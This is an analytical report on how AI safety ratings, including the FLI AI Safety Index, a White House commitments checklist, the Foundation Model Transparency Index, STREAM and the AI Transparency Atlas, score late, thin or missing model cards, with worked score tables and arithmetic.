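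The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and its July 2025 account of the method does not give the number of reviewers per domain. Judging from the published scores, most domains probably had two graders and Existential Safety had three. Each letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so the average of two grades is always a multiple of 0.05. All 35 scores outside Existential Safety are multiples of 0.05, while the Existential Safety scores include 0.67 and 0.23, which fit averages of three grades. Four graders per domain could have produced the same 35 scores by chance, but with that many scores, a few would probably not be multiples of 0.05.

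### Where model cards enter the grades

Model cards matter mainly in one domain, Risk Assessment. Its first indicator covers whether a company systematically tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying a frontier model. The staff took the evidence from model cards and classed the detail as low, moderate or high. Two more indicators rely largely on cards. One covers elicitation, meaning how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools or removing its safeguards. The other covers testing by outsiders before release.

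In other domains, the institute mostly leaves cards out deliberately. The Safety Frameworks sheet covers only the companies' general policies on severe risk. The staff also excluded cards from their count of technical safety research and from an indicator of how openly company leaders discuss extreme risks.

In July 2025, Information Sharing had no indicator for publishing a card on time, although a reader would expect late and missing cards to count there. Its six indicators covered system prompts, published rules for model behaviour, a G7 reporting scheme, answers to the institute's own survey, incident reports and public statements on extreme risks. A card could help a company there only if it contained the system prompt.

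The staff put the evidence about cards on the Risk Assessment sheet, where reviewers have less reason to penalize lateness than they would under the Information Sharing scale. An A in Information Sharing requires transparency that "enables informed safety decisions by all stakeholders". A customer choosing a model in its first week can't make an informed decision without a card, so a reviewer would have good reason to mark down a late one. The Risk Assessment scale is about whether the company would detect a danger in time, so a company that tested thoroughly before launch and published the results a month later might deserve full marks.

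### The lapses in the July 2025 edition

The Future of Life Institute also published the sheet on dangerous-capability evaluations as a separate document. It covers one flagship model per company and ends with an overview of how much each company had disclosed. The table shows that overview beside the Risk Assessment scores.

| Company | Flagship | Document length (pages) | Pages on severe risks | Risk Assessment score |
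|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus | 122 | 36 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 31.5 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | 12.5 | None, but one on general safety | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 22 | None | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No card | – | 0 |

The companies' scores fall in exactly the same order as the number of pages they gave to severe risks. This suggests that the panel penalised thin cards, although reviewers also had other evidence, such as a trial in which Anthropic measured whether its model helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon, so page counts alone didn't determine the scores. The pattern also suggests that the panel penalised xAI no more harshly for having no card than it penalised DeepSeek for a card-like report without any safety results.

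Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best test of whether lateness counted. Google released it on 25 March and published its first card 22 days later, all within the collection period. On the sheet, the staff noted that Google considered the release a "Preview" and planned one technical report per model family. They did not mention the delay, the card's date or that its first version had only six pages. The reviewers graded a version almost three times as long, which in effect fully made up for the late, short original.

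The reviewers had a hint of the launch date, because the staff labelled one benchmark result on the Current Harms sheet "Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25 preview)". But a reviewer would have had to look up the date of the first card to work out the lag. The date matters because the indicator's definition concerns testing before deployment. If Google released the model before it had finished its tests, as Bankston thought possible, it failed on the point the indicator covers, but the sheet had nothing about this.

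The index did include one criticism of Google's card. The staff wrote that it mentioned "third-party external testers" without disclosing any details, which was also PauseAI's complaint. The institute then advised Google to be more open about such tests and to invest more in them. By June Google had published the card but still had not named the testers, so the reviewers saw the missing details but not the delay.

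The grading sheets do not mention GPT-4.1. The staff chose o3 as OpenAI's flagship, and o3 had a detailed card on the day of its release. They also did not examine Deep Research, whose card was 23 days late, as a flagship. In OpenAI's favour, the staff listed the Safety Evaluations Hub, which has the few published safety results for GPT-4.1, as an additional source of transparency covering nine models.

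Grok 4's missing card did not affect the scores because xAI launched the model on 9 July, the last day of grading and 15 days after the evidence cut-off. The institute published the index on 17 July, when Grok 4 still had no card, and noted that the scores did not reflect the release.

Even if the panel had examined Grok 4 without a card, however, xAI's Risk Assessment score could not have fallen. It was already 0, which is only possible if every reviewer in the domain gave the company an F. For Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, the staff had written "No relevant model card found" and added that the launch announcement contained no safety evaluations. Once a company's score in this domain is 0, omitting more cards cannot lower it.

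The reviewers' published comments do not mention timing either. The institute's summary said that the three leading companies had "marginally improved the quality of their model cards" and that the other four mostly lacked cards. The institute advised xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek to publish their evaluations in upcoming model cards. The word "delay" appears on the grading sheets, but never about a card. In one place, staff describe how OpenAI lobbied to delay transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act.

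### December 2025 and July 2026

The panel has since graded companies twice more. The December 2025 edition had eight reviewers, eight companies and 35 indicators, with an evidence cut-off of 8 November 2025. The July 2026 edition had seven reviewers, nine companies and 37 indicators, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. The table gives the Risk Assessment grade and the overall score for the four Western companies whose cards drew the most criticism.

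| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C, 2.10 | B, 2.31 | C+, 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C-, 1.76 | C+, 2.08 | C+, 2.01 |
| Meta | D, 1.06 | D, 1.10 | D+, 1.32 |
| xAI | F, 1.23 | D, 1.17 | D-, 0.65 |

By December 2025, xAI had published the Grok 4 card, 42 days late but 80 days before the cut-off. xAI's Risk Assessment grade rose from an F to a D, which is worth at least 0.17 on the overall score. In its summary of that edition, the Future of Life Institute credits xAI with sharing more about how it assesses risks, and the card is the most likely reason for the higher grade. But the card may not explain the whole rise. DeepSeek also went from an F to a D, even though the institute was still telling it to start publishing system cards, so the new panel may have graded more leniently.

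The summary's only direct comment on Grok 4 is the institute's advice that xAI allow more pre-deployment testing for future models "than what was done for Grok4". The summary does not mention the 42 days after the launch. The institute advised Meta to make "more substantive disclosures in the model card", which is the standard complaint about a thin card.

The December edition also expanded Information Sharing from six indicators to ten, and one of the new indicators covers the Seoul commitments. A reviewer who thinks a late card breaks those commitments could now lower a company's grade on that basis, although the Seoul text sets no deadline. GPT-4.1 could also have become relevant here, since this indicator concerns a company's promises and not its flagship model. But the White House commitments, the only ones that promise a report for each release, have no indicator of their own.

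In July 2026 the institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. None of the 37 titles mentions model cards or the timing of safety documents. By then xAI had published its card for Grok 4.20, at least 49 days late and eight weeks before the cut-off. The company dropped from fourth place to seventh. The Future of Life Institute gives several reasons for the low marks in its summary. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and it said xAI's dangerous-capability evaluations had "gaping holes", such as the lack of any data on whether a model can do AI research. xAI was also among the companies that did not return the survey. The summary does not list lateness as a reason, though several of its complaints would apply to a thin card.

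The institute publishes the index twice a year, most recently in July 2026. The next edition is due around December, when the card for Grok 4.5 will have been public for about five months. Unless the staff start to record dates, the index will probably not reflect that the card was six days late, just as it did not reflect Google's 22-day delay.

### What a lapse can cost

The index averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If *n* reviewers grade a domain and take off a total of *c* points for a lapse, the domain score falls by *c*/*n* and the overall score by *c*/(6*n*).

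If one of four reviewers lowers a company's grade in one domain from B- (2.7) to C+ (2.3), the domain average falls by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017. If all four lower it by a full letter, the domain average falls by 1.0 and the overall score by about 0.17. Judging by the decimals, most domains in July 2025 seem to have had only two graders, which would double each reviewer's influence.

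| Reaction to a lapse in one domain | Overall fall with two graders | Overall fall with four graders |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer goes from B- to C+ | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| One reviewer takes off a full letter | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Every reviewer goes from B- to C+ | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Every reviewer takes off a full letter | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Every reviewer goes from B- to F | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In July 2026, OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, a gap of 0.27. To close that gap through one domain alone, reviewers would have had to lower OpenAI's grade in that domain by an average of 1.62 points, roughly the distance from a C+ to a D-. A panel seems unlikely to do that over one late card, or one missing card for a model like GPT-4.1. If every reviewer lowered the domain grade by a full letter, the gap would shrink by less than two thirds.

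A missing card would lower a company's score much more if it belonged to the flagship. In July 2025, OpenAI had 2.2 in Risk Assessment. If o3 had had no card and the reviewers had treated OpenAI as they treated xAI, OpenAI's overall score would have dropped from 2.10 to 1.73, 0.03 below Google's. The same treatment would have lowered Google's score from 1.76 to 1.46 without changing its rank. The choice of flagship therefore matters more than anything the reviewers do afterwards. Examining o3 instead of GPT-4.1 was reasonable because o3 was more capable, but it meant that the lapse on GPT-4.1 could not lower OpenAI's score.

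Among the weaker companies, much smaller penalties would change the order, because their scores are close together. In December 2025 xAI was fourth with 1.17, followed by Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu AI) with 1.12, Meta with 1.10, DeepSeek with 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud with 0.98. Lowering xAI's grade in one domain by a full letter would have reduced its score to 1.00 and moved it to seventh place. In July 2026, the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differed by only 0.01.

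Letter grades are just as sensitive near a boundary. Google's score of 2.01 in July 2026 was a C by one hundredth of a point. If one of the four reviewers had lowered Google from B- to C+ in a single domain, it would have received a C-. The same change would not have altered OpenAI's letter grade, because its score was well above the next boundary down. The same lapse, judged the same way by the same reviewer, could therefore lower one company's letter grade but not another's.

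### Expert judgement against a visible price

There are good reasons to let experts decide. Several other ratings use checklists with fixed points, which can reward a company for a card that says almost nothing. The panel avoided this, giving Meta a D for a card with one page on severe risks and Google a C- for a card with eight. It also noticed weaknesses that a count of documents would miss. One reviewer objected that even the leading companies usually fail to explain how a test relates to the risk it is supposed to measure. Experts can also react to things that nobody foresaw when choosing the indicators, as the remark about testing Grok 4 shows.

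The panel's weights have large effects, but readers cannot see them. The effect can be measured in one domain of the July 2025 edition, Safety Frameworks, where the evidence came from the non-profit SaferAI. SaferAI had already scored the companies in four equally weighted parts. Its totals were 26% for Meta, 22% for Google and 19% for xAI, but the panel gave all three the same 1.5. The Future of Life Institute attributes such differences to the panel's weightings. One reviewer stressed two of the parts, risk treatment and governance, explaining that without them "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". Counting only those two parts reverses SaferAI's order, with xAI first at 20.5%, Google second at 19.5% and Meta last at 17%.

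The reasoning in this case is defensible and public, but the reasoning behind grades for model cards usually isn't public. Readers can work backward from the final average and sometimes guess the individual grades from its decimals, but they can't find out whether a reviewer noticed a late card or how much it lowered the grade. In the published July 2025 sheets, the boxes for grades and comments are empty, and the reviewers' remarks appear only as selected quotations. The institute acknowledges that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies".

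Changes in the panel make comparisons over time even harder. The July 2026 panel had one new member and was missing two from December 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between those editions, and outsiders can't tell whether the company got worse or a stricter reviewer took over a domain.

A developer deciding whether to hold back a launch for three weeks until the card is ready can learn from the index that a thin card will hurt its grade, but not that a late one will. The treatment of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that a late card won't hurt the grade if it is published before the cut-off.

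Discretion is much harder to justify for dates than for content, because it takes expert judgment to decide whether eight pages on severe risks are enough, while the number of days between a release and its card is a fact. The staff already counted the pages of every card in July 2025. If they had added the dates of the release and the first card, the reviewers would have known about the lag and could still have weighed it as they saw fit. Publishing each reviewer's domain grades without names would also help readers, although with two graders in a domain, the reviewers might not stay anonymous for long.

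## Checklists with fixed criteria

A checklist sets out in advance what a company must have published and how many points each item earns, so an outsider can work out how many points a company loses for a missing or late card. On the AI Safety Index, by contrast, reviewers decide for themselves how much a lapse matters. A checklist's result depends heavily on its wording. Of two academic checklists that share two authors, one ignores lateness and the other has an item that a company fails if it is a single day late.

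### The White House commitments as 30 indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators. They took the text behind each indicator from the commitments, then wrote a pass-or-fail criterion worth one point. They applied the criteria to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two authors separately scored every item, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

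OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the abstract but 53.3% in the results. Most of the difference seems to come from Palantir, which gets three points for protecting model weights in the final tables because it is not known to build frontier models.

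Seven of the indicators cover the sixth commitment, on public reporting. The table gives each indicator's wording, what a company has to publish to earn the point, and the results for Google and OpenAI.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Report capabilities" | Public documentation of what the flagship can do | Yes | Yes |
| "Report limitations" | Limitations of the company's own model, not of AI in general | Yes | No |
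| "Report domains of appropriate use" | The intended uses | Yes | No |
| "Report domains of inappropriate use" | The unintended and prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| "Report safety evaluations" | Tests for severe risks, such as weapons or child safety, and not only for toxicity and bias | Yes | Yes |
| "Report on societal risks" | A description of effects on society, such as unfairness or bias | Yes | Yes |
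| "Report on adversarial testing used to determine appropriateness of deployment" | The results of those tests | No | Yes |
| Total | | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

None of the seven criteria includes a publication date. The one on adversarial testing comes closest, because a test of a model's "fitness for deployment" makes sense only before deployment. But a company would still get the point if it ran the tests in time and published the results a year later. The checklist stays close to the wording of the commitments, which set no deadline for reports. The authors also excluded press reports as evidence, so a journalist's discovery that a card was missing on launch day could not have affected a score. A card published at any time before the evidence cut-off counts in full.

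The scores in the table depend on more judgement than the criteria suggest. Google lost a point because its Gemini report described three types of external testing without giving the results, which is a plain application of the rule. The scoring for limitations is harder to defend. Google earned that point with a short section at the end of the same report. OpenAI lost it because its system card for the o1 model had no "comprehensive description" of limitations, although the written criterion requires only that the limitations be specific to the model. Cohere earned it by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI also lost the point for appropriate uses because its usage policies cover only what customers may not do.

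A company can also earn points without a card. Adobe earned three of the seven with a press release, a list of known problems and a set of user guidelines. All 16 companies earned the point for capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their products can do. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for safety evaluations. IBM and Nvidia had published safety tests but didn't earn that point because they had no results on weapons.

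A score of zero can mean that a company published nothing relevant or that what it published was insufficient, so a missing card and a thin one can look the same on a single indicator. They differ only in the total score, because a thin card earns some points, while a company with no card can earn points only from its other documents.

### What a failed indicator costs

Each of the 30 indicators counts equally, so failing one lowers the total score by about 3.3 percentage points. A lapse usually lowers a developer's AI Safety Index score by much less.

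A missing card lowers a score by several times this amount, because one card supports several indicators. According to the scoring justifications, five of OpenAI's points rest on the o1 system card. Three are in public reporting (safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing), one is for having an internal team attack the model, and one is for covering all the risks listed in the commitments. If OpenAI had released o1 without a card and published nothing in its place, it would have fallen from 25 points to 20 (67%), level with Amazon and Meta and behind Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

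Other items can easily offset a penalty of this size. Anthropic received four points by default for watermarking, because the commitment covers audio and images, which its models don't generate. That is one more than the three reporting points OpenAI earned with its safety results.

However, the study could not have caught any of the lapses of 2025 and 2026, because its cut-off came about a month before OpenAI launched Deep Research. It also covers only companies that signed the commitments, which excludes xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. That scope is reasonable for a study of whether companies keep their promises, but it lets a company avoid a bad score by not signing.

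Wang and colleagues score only one flagship model per company, which further limits their results, as it does those of the AI Safety Index. They acknowledge that the commitments may also cover other models, but a lapse on one of those would not have affected the score. The flagship can also be old, as with Google's Gemini 1.0, whose technical report dates from December 2023, a year before the cut-off. Their evidence for Gemini's intended uses appears to come from the card for Gemma, a separate family of Google models, because no other item in the bibliography fits the citation.

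### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more of a company's work and includes a criterion on timing. A team based mainly at Stanford has published it since 2023, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the third edition in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. That edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.

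Two of the 30 model indicators cover test results at launch. One requires a developer to test the model's capabilities "prior to its release" and to disclose the results "concurrent with release". The other sets the same two conditions for the model's risks. Neither allows a grace period, so on a strict reading a developer fails the risk indicator whether it publishes the results the next day or 22 days after release.

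Of the 13 companies, all except the image company Midjourney disclosed capability results. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the criterion for disclosing risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose capabilities more often because capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks could expose the developer to lawsuits.

#### How the index collects its evidence

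Like the White House study, the index covers one flagship model per company. Participating companies chose their flagship as of May 2025 in consultation with the researchers, who asked them to consider the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its impact on society. OpenAI's flagship was o3, as on the AI Safety Index, so the missing card for GPT-4.1 again did not count. The guidance makes o3 a natural choice, but a company that helps pick its flagship has a reason to prefer a well-documented model.

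The researchers then asked 23 developers to fill in a report covering all 100 indicators within four weeks, or up to six on request. Seven agreed, including Google and OpenAI. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. The remaining developers have no score, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, which declined to take part. Refusing can therefore keep a company off the list, unless the researchers consider it important enough to assess anyway.

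Two researchers scored each item and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. They then sent every company its provisional scores, including companies that had not submitted a report. Companies had a week to respond, and many followed up with emails and meetings. The average company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, which raised its score by 9.71 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

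A company could use this stage to make up for much of what a missing or thin card left out. If it had never published a list of the risks it considered, it could supply one, and the index would then publish the list in the company's report. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2025 edition led some companies to disclose for the first time how they protect their models from theft.

A company could point the researchers to launch-day results they had overlooked, but it could not get results published in April counted as concurrent with a release in March. A late card can therefore lose points on the items about release, but the rest of its content earns points as long as the company published it before the scores became final.

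#### Google, OpenAI and xAI

The average score was 40.69, and IBM scored highest, at 95. The table shows the results for the three companies whose lapses drew the most attention. The rows on risks and mitigations count the indicators most closely tied to a safety card.

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Gemini 2.5 | o3 | Grok 3 |
| Who wrote the report | Google | OpenAI | The researchers |
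| Total score (of 100) | 41 | 35 | 14 |
| Risks (of 5) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mitigations (of 5) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Capability results at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk results at release | No | Yes | No |

Google's failure on risk results fits the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the indicator combines several conditions, and a zero does not show which one Google failed. The researchers may have counted from the first public access and found the card late, or counted from the April Preview and judged the card's risk results inadequate.

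One indicator gives developers a point for disclosing the stages of a model's release. Google earned it by describing how a model moves from internal testing to trusted testers and then to a small share of its users. A gradual rollout also makes it hard to decide which date to measure lateness from. Google could therefore gain a point for explaining its stages and lose one for publishing its risk results after the public stage had begun.

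xAI's result is closer to that of an omitted card. The AI Safety Index staff found no card for Grok 3, and the company scored nothing on the ten indicators for risks and mitigations. It still passed on capability results, so a developer can earn the timing point for capabilities with a launch announcement that contains benchmark scores and no safety tests. Grok 4's card appeared in August 2025, while the researchers were hearing from companies about their scores, but it described a different model.

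#### The price of a late card

If Google had published adequate risk results on the day of the release, it would have scored 42 instead of 41. OpenAI earned that point by publishing its o3 card promptly. It was four points ahead of Google on risks and mitigations together, but Google finished six points ahead overall. Google earned three more points than OpenAI for explaining where its training data came from, and two more for describing how outsiders can get access to its models. These subjects belong in a transparency index, but including them makes the total nearly useless for judging whether a company documents safety tests on time.

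A developer loses more points for omitting a card than for publishing one late. OpenAI scored seven points on the ten indicators for risks and mitigations. If all seven depended on the o3 card, releasing the model without one could have cut its score from 35 to 28. The loss on those indicators could also have been smaller, since OpenAI could have put some of the same information in its report to the researchers. A late card would have lost it one point, or two if the capability results were also late. The average company gained several times as many points by answering the researchers' emails.

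The effort a company puts into the questionnaire is a serious confounder. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. Anthropic scored 46, more than Google or OpenAI, without submitting a report, so not taking part can't be the only reason xAI scored 14. Klyman, who co-wrote both checklists, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised the scores by then, that he had no further part in the project and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

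The scores are also a poor guide to change over time, because 91 of the 100 indicators were replaced or rewritten for 2025, and several were deliberately made stricter. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which the 2025 report presents as a decline in transparency. Some companies did withdraw information that they had disclosed before, but the scores from the two years measure largely different things.

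### Weights

Both checklists give every indicator the same weight, and that choice affects the scores. If the White House scores averaged the eight commitments instead of the 30 indicators, OpenAI would get 85%, Anthropic 77%, Microsoft 74% and Google 72%, which would move Microsoft ahead of Google with the same answers. Each of the seven public reporting indicators would be worth about 1.8 points instead of 3.3, while each of the two third-party reporting indicators would be worth 6.25. A company would then lose more than three times as many points for failing to set up a bounty programme for reporting flaws as for publishing no safety evaluations.

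AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies on safety, uses a weighted scorecard. Wang and colleagues list it among earlier efforts to score AI companies. Explicit weights let the compiler count the items that matter most for safety more heavily than, say, the disclosure of water use. A lapse then lowers the total by the category's weight multiplied by the criterion's share of that category. For example, if safety testing made up 20% of the total and publication at release made up a tenth of that category, a late card would lower the score by two points out of 100.

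Weighting changes how much a criterion counts, but it can't account for lapses that no criterion covers or that happened after the last update. AI Lab Watch last updated its scorecard in September 2025, so it can't reflect xAI's late cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5.

### Strengths and limits of yes-or-no items

The main advantage of a checklist is that readers can check the scores. A reader who disagrees with the score for Google's limitations section can look up the criterion and the justification, change the score and recalculate the total. Readers of the AI Safety Index can't do this, because the individual grades are confidential. Written criteria also tell developers what they need to publish. For example, a company that wants the point for adversarial testing knows it has to publish results, not just describe the method.

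Fixed criteria reduce disagreement between scorers but don't remove it. The two people who scored companies against the White House commitments initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to vague wording in the commitments. Scorers for the transparency index, which has more detailed definitions, initially disagreed on about a tenth. That is still more than ten indicators per company before discussion, while lateness affects one or two. A ranking that depends on a point or two is therefore fragile.

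The other weakness is that a yes-or-no item can't give partial credit for a late card. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a scorer applied both rules to three releases: Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got a card after 22 days, Grok 4, which got one after 42 days, and GPT-4.1, which had none. Under the White House criteria, the Gemini and Grok cards would earn the same points as cards published on launch day. Under the transparency index's criterion for risk results, all three releases would fail, so Google would get no more credit for its late card than OpenAI would for never publishing one.

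Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no indicators can be reductive, but point out that many small ones can add up to a finer scale. This would work well for the transparency index, which could replace its risk indicator with three: whether the developer tested the model before release, whether it published the results, and whether it did so by the day of release. A late card would then earn more than a missing one, and readers could see which condition a company had failed.

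A checklist could also set a deadline some time after release, which has some merit because a same-day rule may push developers to rush their tests. With a 30-day limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pass and Grok 4 would fail. But a developer would lose nothing by waiting until day 30, and people who started using the model on its first day would go a month without the card.

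## Measuring what a card contains

A publication deadline achieves little if a company can meet it with a nearly empty document. Yes-or-no items catch the emptiest cards, but one sentence on biological risk can earn the same point as thirty pages. Researchers have therefore built finer measures of content, some of which score documents automatically.

### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

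In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should disclose when it uses a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) to test a model for chemical and biological misuse. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what the developer should state |
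|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model it tested |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the scores are |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | How long its safety team had to study the results before release |

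On each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting a minimum requirement, a full point for also meeting a further one, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report earns half a point on uncertainty by giving a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true score) and its level, such as 95%. To earn the other half, it must also state how many times the developer ran the test and present the figures in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph.

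Only the text of a single document counts. A company gets no credit for a benchmark's human scores if its card leaves them out, even if they are in the benchmark's paper. A company may hold back details that could help an attacker, but it must share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the card.

Points depend on what is reported, not on how good the tests are. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", since the aim is to give outsiders enough information to notice the flaws.

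### Scores for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard they had co-written, to three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then all three settled disagreements in a meeting. Google's report had only one initial scorer because time was short. The three researchers asked the companies' safety teams for objections before finalising the scores.

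Each benchmark in a report received its own score. The table shows each company's best-reported benchmark, and a criterion counts as met if the report earned at least half a point on it.

| Report | Date | Best-reported benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Part of LAB-Bench (biology research tasks) | 11 of 23 |
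| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | A virology test and a test of weapons-related knowledge (tied) | 5 of 19 |

These counts are generous in two ways. A report that met 11 criteria could have earned anything from 5.5 to 11 points, depending on how many it met in full. Other benchmarks in the same report could also meet fewer criteria. OpenAI met 11 for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

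The number of applicable criteria varies because some are alternatives. The criteria on graders don't apply to a multiple-choice test, and a test with no human comparison has two criteria on baselines instead of three. A multiple-choice test should therefore have 19 or 20 applicable criteria, and a test with graded answers 22 or 23. This is presumably why Reed and colleagues refer to 23 criteria in total, although the standard lists 28.

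By this arithmetic, two of the published totals look wrong. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended answers, so its total of 20 applicable criteria seems too low. LAB-Bench is multiple choice, so its total of 23 seems too high. Reed and colleagues may have swapped the two numbers. If so, Anthropic's report met 55% of the applicable criteria and OpenAI's met 48%, instead of the reverse. Google's met 26% either way.

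The missing details can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the gap was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the virology test, but Google's document gave readers no reason to suspect that the model was at expert level.

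OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores for the virology test, while only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Reed and colleagues found that eight of their 23 criteria were fully met by at least one company, and another eight were partly met. No company met the other seven. For example, none gave an example question or stated which results would have changed its conclusion about the risk.

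### Late and missing cards under STREAM

For Google, Reed and colleagues scored the *Gemini 2.5 Pro* card of 27 June 2025, which Google had updated for the model's general availability, rather than the document critics had attacked in April. In the June card, Google refers readers to a separate technical report for details of the architecture. If Google disclosed details of its biological tests only in that report, the single-document rule gave it no credit for them.

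The April card would have been almost impossible to score, because STREAM applies to reported benchmarks and that card has no chemical or biological results. Reed and colleagues would also have excluded it, because they chose only reports with information relevant to STREAM. They mention that some companies had published no report for their flagship model or too little to compare. The study drops missing cards from its sample instead of scoring them zero, which makes the industry look better than it is.

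STREAM also does not measure how long after a model's release its card is published. The closest criterion gives credit for disclosing how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release. A developer that gave its team three days and published the card six weeks after launch could still earn full credit on this criterion by disclosing the three days. Google's 5 of 19 would have been the same if the June card had come out in March.

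### The AI Transparency Atlas

STREAM covers one kind of test in one area of risk, and scoring a single report takes several people. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, wanted to score all of a model's public documentation without human scorers. They divided the subject matter into eight weighted sections:

| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% |
| Critical risk | 20% |
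| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

Critical risk covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety and privacy. Safety evaluation covers subjects such as jailbreaks, deception and invented facts. The program works through the subsections one at a time:

1. It writes search queries about the model and the subject, such as jailbreaks.
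2. A commercial search service returns passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories.
3. Three language models separately read the passages and label the subject as detailed, mentioned or absent.
4. The program takes the majority label and adds up the results by weight.

Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The models lost the most points on deception (148), invented facts (124) and child safety (116). Each of these subjects is worth four points per model, or 200 across all 50, so developers missed about three quarters of the available credit for deception.

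The scores of individual companies are much less certain. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers, so the program's error rate is unknown. They validated it by running it on many kinds of model, which doesn't show that its labels are right. Taking a majority of three models removes some random errors, but it can't recover a document that the search missed or correct a mistake that all three models make. The paper also doesn't explain how many points a "mentioned" label earns, or what happens when the three models choose three different labels. It refers to 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36.

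The ranking is also odd. Mamirov and colleagues score xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80%, and in one place add Meta. When they discuss the documents themselves, they credit OpenAI's GPT-5 card with the most extensive safety evaluations and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card with the most granular reporting. Yet OpenAI isn't among the leaders they name, perhaps because its average includes other models, and Anthropic scores no better than xAI. With only three labels, a careful paragraph and a careful chapter can both count as "detailed", so the score doesn't reward the chapter's extra depth.

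### Testing the Atlas against xAI's record

xAI's 80% is a good test of whether a completeness score registers lateness, because few companies have a worse record on dates. The Atlas was compiled around December 2025. By then the Grok 4 card, which came 42 days after the model, had been online for more than three months, and xAI had published the Grok 4.1 card on time. Mamirov and colleagues cite the Grok 4.1 card and do not discuss the earlier delay.

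A completeness score like this one cannot show that a card was late once the card has been published. The only date among the 36 subsections is the model's release date, and a company earns half a point just by stating it. If someone had run the program on Grok 4 on 1 August 2025, it would have found no card and presumably given a low score for safety. A month later, it would have found the card and given the same score as if xAI had published it on launch day.

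An Atlas score can partly hide a missing card, because the Atlas accepts evidence from anywhere on the public web. OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, but the model's scores on OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub cover subjects worth up to 13 of the Atlas's 25 points for safety evaluation. Under STREAM's single-document rule, there would be nothing to score for GPT-4.1.

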